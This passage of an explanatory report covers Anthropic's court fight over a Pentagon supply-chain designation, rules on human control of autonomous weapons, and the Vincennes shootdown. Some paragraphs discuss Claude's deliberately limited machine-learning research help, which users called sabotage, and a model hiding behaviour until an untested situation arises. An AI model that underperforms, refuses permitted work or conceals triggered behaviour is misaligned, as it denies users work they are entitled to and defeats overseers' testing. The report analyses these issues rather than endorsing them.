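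Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach". She read "manipulate" in light of the nearby statutory terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception. She wrote that the majority had made any contractor a risk if it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the department thought unreasonable.

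The two courts disagreed less about the statutes than the results suggest. The appeals court's majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The courts disagreed more directly about motive. Lin pointed to the insults in the official posts and to Michael's complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals court looked at the sequence of demand, refusal and exclusion. Lin was also judging the government-wide ban and the boycott, which are much harder to explain as caution about one product.

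On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a thin basis for that forecast, and the petition was apparently still pending when he wrote on 20 November. Until the court acts, the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude in the department's systems.

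### Who should set the terms

The case for the government is that it answers to voters. A president who misuses the armed forces can lose an election, and Congress can cut off the money, but nobody elected Amodei or Musk. The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank that backed the Pentagon in the appeals court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But it argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A force that buys from ten suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, would also struggle to plan, and there would be no time to call a vendor in the 90 seconds that Michael allows for a Golden Dome interception.

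This is a strong reason to insist on the term and to buy elsewhere if a supplier refuses. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The same argument is a much weaker reason to punish the supplier, since a company that loses the contract no longer has any veto. The word "lawful" also leaves the executive to decide for itself what is permitted where the law is silent or old, and the public may not find out for years.

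Anthropic's case is strongest on autonomous weapons. A manufacturer knows how its product fails, and it would be reckless to sell a lift for loads it expects to snap the cable. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from the company's "understanding of how these particular models behave", and he offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. A firm that knowingly sold an unreliable weapon might also share the blame, and perhaps the liability, for the deaths the weapon caused.

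If a supplier forbids a use because its product is unreliable, that limit should end when the product becomes reliable, and the supplier shouldn't be the only judge of that. Anthropic would have been in a better position if it had named a test that Claude had to pass and let the Pentagon run it. The limit on surveillance can't rest on reliability, because Claude might become very good at surveillance, which is part of what worries Amodei. Anthropic based that limit on a political judgement about what the law ought to forbid. Companies are free to refuse work on such grounds, but they can't claim engineering expertise as the reason.

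The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, has argued that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or its suppliers, should set the rules for military AI. A contract binds one supplier, can stay secret and can be changed whenever both parties agree. Within a day, the Pentagon switched from a supplier that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare to one that prohibited it only where another rule did, without a vote in Congress. A statute would apply to every model the department uses, including any it builds itself.

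Congress hadn't acted when the contracts came up, and suppliers still had to sign or refuse them. Bills are now pending, but even a good statute would not settle the whole dispute, because a supplier may think its product will perform badly in a legal use. Companies could still refuse to sell unless Congress also compelled them to.

### Is influence over a model a security risk?

The appeals court majority relied on the idea that Anthropic's ability to shape Claude was itself a danger. Anthropic had argued that it has no back door. The majority answered that the company trains every new version and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", a line Bot Mutiny quotes from the opinion. The department can keep an old model out of Anthropic's reach, but it will soon want a better one, which Anthropic will have trained.

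In November 2026 users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesman denied that the company degrades such answers when the model is in use, but said it had "limited some AI research skills in training" for its latest model. Although this was a commercial model and the spokesman acknowledged the limit openly, the case shows that a supplier can weaken a chosen skill before delivery, with no connection to the customer's machines afterwards.

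Testing reduces the Pentagon's need to trust a supplier but can't remove it. If a new model wrongly refuses one relevant request in 1,000, a test with 1,000 independent requests has a 63 percent chance of catching at least one refusal, and a test with 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. Such tests work for ordinary flaws, which turn up more or less at random, but they work badly against a developer who wants to hide something, because the model could behave normally until it meets a situation that no tester thought to include.

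The same reasoning applies to every company that trains a model. If Claude is a risk because Anthropic can influence it, then OpenAI's models are also a risk, and OpenAI says it keeps its own safety software running after delivery. By that measure, the Pentagon replaced a supplier that could not reach its model after delivery with one that could. The majority avoided this problem by considering willingness as well as ability, since Anthropic had refused a contract term and might build its objections into a later version. But a supplier that states its limits is easier to plan around than one that accepts every term despite private doubts, and penalizing suppliers for stating their limits gives them a reason to keep quiet.

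The government's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of hidden sabotage. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers said the California designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. Someone who believed Anthropic might poison its model would surely worry about the code the model wrote. The government was also discussing the use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity while it defended the designation.

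Katsas's remark that the model is unpredictable gives the Pentagon a fair reason to worry about depending on Claude. But Amodei had also said roughly the same thing about letting Claude run a weapon, and a contract that allows all lawful uses doesn't make the model any more predictable.

A customer can reduce the danger without judging a supplier's motives. It can hold its own copy of the model, test each new version before accepting it, require the supplier to disclose every built-in refusal, and keep a second supplier ready. These steps cost money, and the majority accepted that the Pentagon could prefer to drop Claude entirely rather than face the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use of it. But dropping one company leaves the department just as dependent on the next. The June 2026 presidential memorandum addresses the problem more directly, because its rule against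 unapproved outside interference would cover every supplier. If the Pentagon applied that rule evenly, it would demand more changes from a company that hosts its own model than from one that hands over a copy it can no longer access.

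## Government and treaty rules on human control

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on other rules, including the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The directive does not require a human in the loop or on the loop. It allows a weapon to choose and attack targets without supervision if senior officials have approved the weapon and people have used enough judgment in deciding how to use it.

Congress is considering stricter rules on automated weapons, and governments have discussed international ones in Geneva for more than ten years. By early December 2026, neither effort had produced a binding law on how much control a person must keep over these weapons.

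### The judgment standard

The Department of Defense requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgment concerns the use of force as a whole, so a person doesn't have to consider each shot. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), says the standard requires "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, not manual control. In Sayler's example, a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own.

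Other parts of the directive make the standard more specific. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch its functions on and off. The armed services must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy's countermeasures. A commander who sends a loitering weapon over a stretch of sea could meet all these conditions without seeing the ship it attacks.

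The directive also allows for some attacks going wrong. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It is reasonable not to require the lowest possible risk, since a weapon that never fired would meet that standard. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, and instead assigns the Pentagon's research and engineering office to oversee how minimum thresholds are set.

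The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, which probably include much of the software that staff use to find targets, such as Maven. The directive therefore mainly covers the last steps of an attack and barely addresses a mistaken identification that an officer has already approved.

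### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon normally needs two approvals. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. Engineers can build early prototypes before the first approval because formal development begins only after a preliminary design review or a similar milestone.

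At the first review, the officials examine the design and the plans for testing it. Among other things, they check whether the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to everything that is not a target. At the second review, they look for evidence that the weapon works, that its operators are properly trained, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

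Four kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and crewless vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming

The last three may attack only equipment ("materiel"). A crewed aircraft presumably counts as equipment, so this limit protects soldiers on foot better than it protects pilots. Exempt weapons must still meet the judgment standard and pass ordinary tests and a legal review.

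The exemption for supervised defences covers Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot in their usual roles, where a crew may have only seconds to respond. But it also means a new Patriot could enter service without the senior review, despite the original's history of misclassifying tracks.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need if any one of the four officials involved asks for it. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of granting a waiver, with an unclassified explanation and an expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress should also require notice when a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

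The Department of Defense wrote the judgment standard into the first version of the directive in 2012 and kept it in the 2023 version, which changed other provisions.

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Must match the intended time | Must match the intended time, area and other conditions |
| Defensive weapons exempt from review | Those on crewed platforms or at staffed bases, if they don't select people as targets | Also networked defences and those protecting drones or crewless vessels, if they select only equipment |
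| Loss of the radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing its own targets | No separate rule |
| AI | No separate rules | Must follow five principles, including the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves |
| Waivers | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

Two of these changes matter less than they seem to. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the radio fails has an autonomous mode, so it still needs senior review under the 2023 version. The waiver clause no longer exempts the legal review, but another paragraph of the directive, which the waiver doesn't cover, requires the services to carry one out.

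The department can make larger changes without a vote in Congress. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave it until early September to update the directive.

### Whether "appropriate" needs a definition

The standard of appropriate human judgment "has lacked a clear definition", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Officials who want a weapon could therefore approve it and describe whatever human judgment remained as appropriate. Just Security points to a more basic problem, the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

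The American delegation defended the wording in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. It argued that no single level of human judgment suits every situation, because the appropriate level varies between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

Earlier weapons support this argument. A single human decision in advance was probably enough for a CAPTOR minefield in deep water, but not for LOCAAS over countryside with roads. A rule requiring a person to approve every target would have banned both, along with any shipboard gun that has one second to react.

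The Pentagon could keep its standard flexible and still publish, for each weapon it approves, what people must decide, what they must know when they decide it, and why officials thought that was enough. The directive doesn't require this. Congress has ordered annual reports on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029, which helps its members, but the public would still struggle to tell whether a weapon like LOCAAS won approval because sensors had improved or because officials had become less cautious.

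### The Senate's 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year, and members often use it to put limits on the Pentagon. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft for fiscal year 2027 that would write the judgment standard into law and define it in more detail. The Arms Control Association reports that most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

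The Senate committee's text would require autonomous weapons to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack. The weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control and would have to send operators enough data to monitor them. This goes further than the directive, which lets senior officials approve a weapon that nobody can supervise after launch. A munition that searches for targets where no radio link can reach it would be hard to reconcile with the committee's text, unless supervision could end at launch.

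The weapons would also have to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets. After the Tornado shootdown, such a record could have shown investigators which criteria the aircraft had met. A missile battery can keep records easily because firing doesn't destroy it, but a drone that explodes when it attacks would have to transmit its records first, and jamming could prevent that.

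A new repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters and the people involved survive to describe them. No such repository existed in 1991, so the Patriot missile system's near misses are known only from anecdotes.

The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. That office may not have the staff to do it, because the administration's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

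The draft would also forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", turning earlier American pledges into law. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets.

The House draft is looser. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force. The Senate's draft is much more detailed, but it doesn't mention the deputy secretary's power to waive the review, so it is unclear whether that power would survive. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would also create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, and Hegseth announced his own version of the command later that year.

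The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text; its announcement doesn't mention autonomous weapons. The House published a version the same day, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers still had differences to settle. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on autonomy in crewless ships and on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. The June provisions on supervision and records are therefore one committee's proposals, and they bind nobody unless both chambers pass them and the president signs the bill.

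### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the convention. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, sets out wording on which the group had provisionally reached consensus, on the understanding that no part of it would be final until all of it was settled.

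The draft describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still fits this description if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. An Aegis ship in its automatic setting therefore fits, even though the crew wrote the rule it follows. The CAPTOR mine would apparently fit too, although the American directive excludes mines. The group left open whether to exclude some types of system later.

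The draft prohibits any autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or that nobody could use lawfully. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. These bans mostly apply existing humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, to a new kind of weapon. The draft mainly adds that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep both the use of the weapon and its effects within the law. It says states should ensure this through five measures.

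The draft says that the weapon should be operated under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations. That assessment has to cover the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets, with due regard for ethics. The draft doesn't say that anyone must repeat the assessment for each target.

The people responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target it can attack, how long and where it can operate, and how many attacks it can make. A crew can already write limits like these into an Aegis doctrine statement.

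The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, including through machine learning during the mission. This would count against a system that asks a captain for permission to exceed a limit, gets no reply and fires anyway.

States should make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A munition with a timer and no radio link would therefore be allowed, much as the 1907 Hague Convention allowed drifting mines that became harmless within an hour.

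Finally, the draft says states should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects". Soldiers are not objects, so this could be read as excluding weapons that target people, but the draft doesn't say so directly.

Under the draft, states may not use a prohibited weapon, but they only "should" take the five measures. The draft also uses "should" for testing, training, legal reviews of new or modified weapons, and steps against automation bias. The phrase "context-appropriate" is open to the same criticism as the Pentagon's "appropriate", since each government would decide for itself what a context required.

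### What the September report removed

The group ended three years of work on 5 September 2026 with a weaker report. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, says Russia and the United States insisted on changes to provisions that many states supported. The report still describes autonomous weapons, says that the law requires human judgement and control, and restricts weapons that cannot comply.

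| December 2025 draft | September 2026 report | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Rules apply to design, development and use | No reference to design or development | Less pressure on manufacturers to build in limits and means of stopping |
| Compliance with international law, "in particular" humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only | Leaves out human rights law, which also covers policing |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference to ethics | Weakens objections to uses that are legal but that people find wrong |

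The loss of design and development probably matters most. A commander can shorten a mission or limit it to a smaller area, but can't add an override that the engineers left out.

Human Rights Watch adds that the report dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. None of these words appears in the December draft, so negotiators must have discussed them in other versions. Traceability would have helped investigators for much the same reason as the Senate's target-selection records.

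### What governments want

The United States favours voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist, a legal news service. This fits its domestic policy, which relies on a standard that the Pentagon interprets and can rewrite. Russia contends that new law is unnecessary because humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

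China has supported a very narrow ban on autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" ones, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. A weapon would apparently need all five characteristics to be prohibited, so the ban would not cover one with an off switch.

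Most of the other governments taking part hold that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. In November the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, though being open to one commits a government to very little.

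Russia is right that existing law applies. An attack on civilians is illegal whether a person or a machine fires the weapon. But the law doesn't specify how long a weapon may search or whether anyone must be able to stop it, and commanders need answers on both points before they switch it on. Voluntary norms could also provide those answers, and quickly, if the countries that make these weapons followed them. However, a government under pressure in a war could drop a voluntary norm without breaking a binding commitment.

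### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Seventy of the convention's 128 parties are a majority, but the parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and fell into disarray that day when Russia blocked the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the main proposal changed over the week.

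| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
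| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which is sympathetic to a treaty, and some of his account comes from hallway conversations. Delegates told him that Russia's head of delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Jurist reports the same result and the same opposition from the United States and Russia.

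If the talks failed, the majority would get nothing, but a government that preferred no treaty would get what it wanted. Russia could therefore wait, while the majority had to keep weakening its proposal. By 2:00 on Saturday, the proposal no longer promised a binding treaty, and Russia still refused it.

The result is a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only after the drafting whether to make it binding, and any one of them can block that decision too. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

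The one advantage of consensus is that the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons take part and must agree to any resulting rules. Governments that lost patience with the CCW negotiated treaties elsewhere that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither, and five European countries that border Russia have since left the mine treaty. Løvold thinks that states serious about regulating autonomous weapons will now have to work outside the convention as well. They could get stronger rules, but the rules would at first bind mainly the governments that already wanted them.

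### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

On 19 November, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing over the mandate, Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military uses of AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him calling this "very important".

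Bessent described the agreement in two ways, first saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version could cover a ship's gun in automatic mode, but the second would not, because shooting down one missile is hardly a major operation. Being involved is also a weak requirement, because a commander who activates an autonomous weapon is involved in what it does even if the commander never learns what it attacked.

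That month, Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. China described the agreement more broadly and vaguely, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. It may still be a useful basis for later talks, but officers on either side could not use it to decide whether a particular weapon was allowed.

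### One missile battery under three sets of rules

Suppose an American missile battery defends an air base and can hit targets 60 km away. In automatic mode it fires at anything that meets the conditions its crew has entered, and an operator can halt each engagement. A civilian airport lies 40 km from the base.

Under the directive, this is a supervised autonomous weapon, so nobody has to approve each shot. It needs no senior review if the Army intends to use it only against equipment targets, to defend the base locally from sudden or massed attacks. The Army must still test it, review its legality, train the crew and give operators a clear way to switch it off.

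The limits of the exemption are less clear. The directive doesn't define "local", so it's uncertain whether defending a base can include firing at an aircraft 60 km away. It's also hard to call a single slow aircraft a time-critical attack when the crew has four minutes to decide. If the commander moved the battery to cover an empty stretch of front line, it would no longer be defending an installation, so the regional command would need specific approval to use automatic mode there.

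The Geneva draft would place more emphasis on the conditions the crew enters. The battery fits the description of an autonomous weapon, so the government should limit its targets, area, hours and number of engagements. A rule to fire at anything that failed to answer an identification query would be hard to defend, because it wouldn't confine the battery to military objects. A rule to fire only at objects with the speed and path of a ballistic missile would be much easier to justify, even with an airport nearby.

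| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's June draft | Geneva draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each shot | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Checks before use | Tests and legal review, with senior review only outside the exemption | The existing reviews, written into law with criteria for testing | Tests and legal review, as measures states "should" take |
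| Limits on automatic fire | Must match the commander's and operator's intentions | Must comply with the law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy | Should cover target types, area, duration and number of attacks |
| Means of stopping it | Operator can end an engagement | Operator can end an engagement, with a fail-safe return to manual control | Timely deactivation, self-deactivation or both |
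| After a mistake | No central record required | Records of target selection, and an entry in the repository | Internal investigation of possible violations |
| Legal force | Department policy | None unless enacted | None |

All three texts would let the battery fire automatically at a ballistic missile. If an aircraft took off from the airport and flew toward the base without answering the radio, the directive and the Senate draft would leave American commanders and officials to decide whether automatic fire was appropriate, and the Geneva draft would leave that decision to the government that owned the battery. If the crew halted the engagement just in time, only the Senate draft would require someone to report the near miss to a central repository, where other crews and engineers might learn from it.

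## Who answers when an automated weapon kills the wrong people

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis computers had recorded the engagement second by second, so investigators could compare the system's data with what the crew reported. Few mistaken attacks are so well documented, yet no person, company or government ever accepted liability for this one.

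### What Aegis showed and what the crew reported

Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats that morning after a group of them had fired on its helicopter. Four minutes after the ship opened fire, an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its route led toward the ship.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. According to its report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the crewman in charge of identification announced an F-14 after he saw a brief signal with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. His equipment picked up signals at a distance that he set by hand, and the setting did not change as an aircraft moved. He had left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, so the signal probably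 came from a military aircraft on the ground there.

| | Recorded Aegis data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Only a code of the type airliners use, which military aircraft can also send | A military code, and therefore an F-14 |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to almost 13,000 feet at launch | Descending in the last minute |
| Speed | Rising gradually to about 385 knots | Increasing, and later given as 445 knots |
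| Route | Inside a civil airway, about 3 nautical miles from its centre line | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

Captain Will Rogers, who commanded Vincennes, told his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Less had no live data link, so he could not check the identification. The ship sent warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, but Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb to listen to the civilian one.

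One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. He held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The gunboats and a jammed gun took up most of his attention. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a crewman who passed track information to the commanders began reporting that it was descending. Twenty to thirty seconds later, Rogers decided to fire and turned the firing key himself. Two missiles hit the Airbus 8 miles from the ship.

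Fogarty never fully explained the reports of a descent. The crewman may have misread his console, or he may have called out the shrinking range and others mistook it for altitude. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits the evidence to the attack he expects. Later recollections did not settle the question. A supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, which was its height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

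Bode and Watts offer another explanation, that the crew may have read a different aircraft's figures as the Airbus's. Aegis had automatically changed the Airbus's track number from 4474 to 4131, then given the old number to a US Navy jet that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked for 4474 would have received the jet's figures. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have used the old number. One operator called up 4474 for five seconds and found an aircraft flying at 448 knots, close to the speed that Vincennes later reported for the Airbus. The match is suggestive, but the published records don't show that the crewman who reported the descent had looked at that track.

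### An inquiry without punishment

The first public account repeated the crew's errors. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his statements with Fogarty's findings.

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, mostly agreed but issued a letter of censure to the officer who advised Rogers on air threats. The officer had passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without checking them, although the readout in front of him showed it climbing. Crowe thought the officer was not culpable, and argued that such a letter was meant to be private, which the publicity had made impossible. Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, had the letter withdrawn.

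Crowe put the principal responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, while Fogarty said only that Iran shared it. Iran's controllers failed to warn the pilots, but they had sent the aircraft along an established civil route, and the US Justice Department later told the International Court of Justice that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters.

Iran had taken the United States to that court, and the two governments settled in 1996, before the judges ruled on who was at fault. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million, or about $213,000 for each person killed, according to The Black Vault. It paid *ex gratia*, without accepting a legal duty to do so.

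### Koohi v. United States

Relatives of some of the dead also sued in American courts, accusing the Navy of negligence and the makers of Aegis of selling a defective design. A trial judge dismissed the claims, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

Two of the three judges held that courts could hear such a case. Courts had reviewed military decisions before, and the families wanted only money, so the court would not be telling commanders how to fight. The obstacle was sovereign immunity, the rule that people can sue the government only where it has agreed to be sued. Congress has allowed many negligence claims, but not those arising from combat "during time of war". Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the judges read the phrase as covering any significant armed conflict.

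They gave three reasons why Congress would have wanted this exception. Fear of lawsuits might make soldiers too cautious in battle. War also harms so many innocent people that it would make little sense to compensate only the victims of negligence. And few Americans would want to punish sailors for mistakes they made while defending their own lives. It therefore didn't matter how carefully the crew had acted, or whether American missiles "turn out to be 'smart' or dumb".

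The manufacturers had no sovereign immunity, but the judges held that in combat neither the government nor its suppliers owe a "duty of reasonable care" to the people they direct force against. The judges reasoned that letting the families collect damages from the manufacturers would impose the duty that Congress had meant to exclude.

These reasons are more convincing for protecting the crew than the companies. An engineer designing a display years earlier isn't in danger, and might take more care if a bad design could lead to a lawsuit. The risk of such a lawsuit wouldn't make a captain hesitate. The judges also said that Aegis was not meant to protect "enemy forces or persons associated with those forces", a description that fits airline passengers from six countries poorly. A better argument for protecting the companies is that they would add the cost of lawsuits to their prices, so the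 government would pay for combat mistakes anyway.

### Would more automation have saved the airliner?

Work blames the shootdown on the "cognitive overload" of the ship's commanders and argues that better automation for combining data might have prevented it. Fogarty's findings support this view, because he concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, so others had to read it to him from their consoles. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into displaying altitude on those screens and making the identification equipment follow a selected track. Both changes addressed causes of the mistake and would have left all decisions with the same people.

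But the crew also relied too much on one of their machines. The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with a signal on a screen, which several people accepted without asking where it came from. Bode and Watts argue that "human error" is too simple an explanation when designers leave people with a small but very complex task. They cite reports that several senior crew members were uncomfortable with the computerised work Aegis required.

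They also contrast Vincennes with USS Sides, a nearby frigate without Aegis, whose captain saw no threat in the same aircraft. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Sides was not fighting gunboats and its captain could have reached the same judgement about a real fighter. His reasons included the aircraft's path relative to his own ship and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of his crew did think it was an airliner and say they told an officer, but that officer did not remember hearing it.

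Work's argument therefore holds for automation that helps people see what the sensors have found, but not for automatic firing. Crowe pointed out that Aegis had never been able to identify aircraft types, and a badly written doctrine statement could have killed the same passengers even if no one had misread a console.

### Four legal routes

Victims and prosecutors can try to hold four kinds of defendant to account: the operator, the commander, the state and the manufacturer.

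| Route | What someone must prove | Where automation makes proof harder |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability of the operator | The operator attacked civilians and had the required intent or knowledge | The operator may honestly have believed the machine's identification |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate committed a crime, and a commander with effective control knew or should have known but failed to prevent or punish it | A machine cannot commit a crime |
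| State responsibility | The conduct counts as the state's and broke an international obligation | Evidence about precautions may lie in secret designs and test results |
| Contractor liability | A defect caused the deaths, and no legal protection for military suppliers applies | The weapon may have worked exactly as the government specified |

An operator can generally be convicted under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, only if they acted with intent and knowledge. An honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the operator lacked them. The United States hasn't joined the court, but the Vincennes crew would have had a good defence there because they believed they were attacking a fighter. Military law can require less. An American court-martial can convict someone of dereliction of duty for negligence. Crist's complaint against the air adviser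 came close to that charge, and it was plausible because the adviser had a correct readout in front of him. An operator who sees only a program's label has nothing to check it against, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove negligence. Neither argument would help an operator who switched on a weapon knowing that it would hit civilians.

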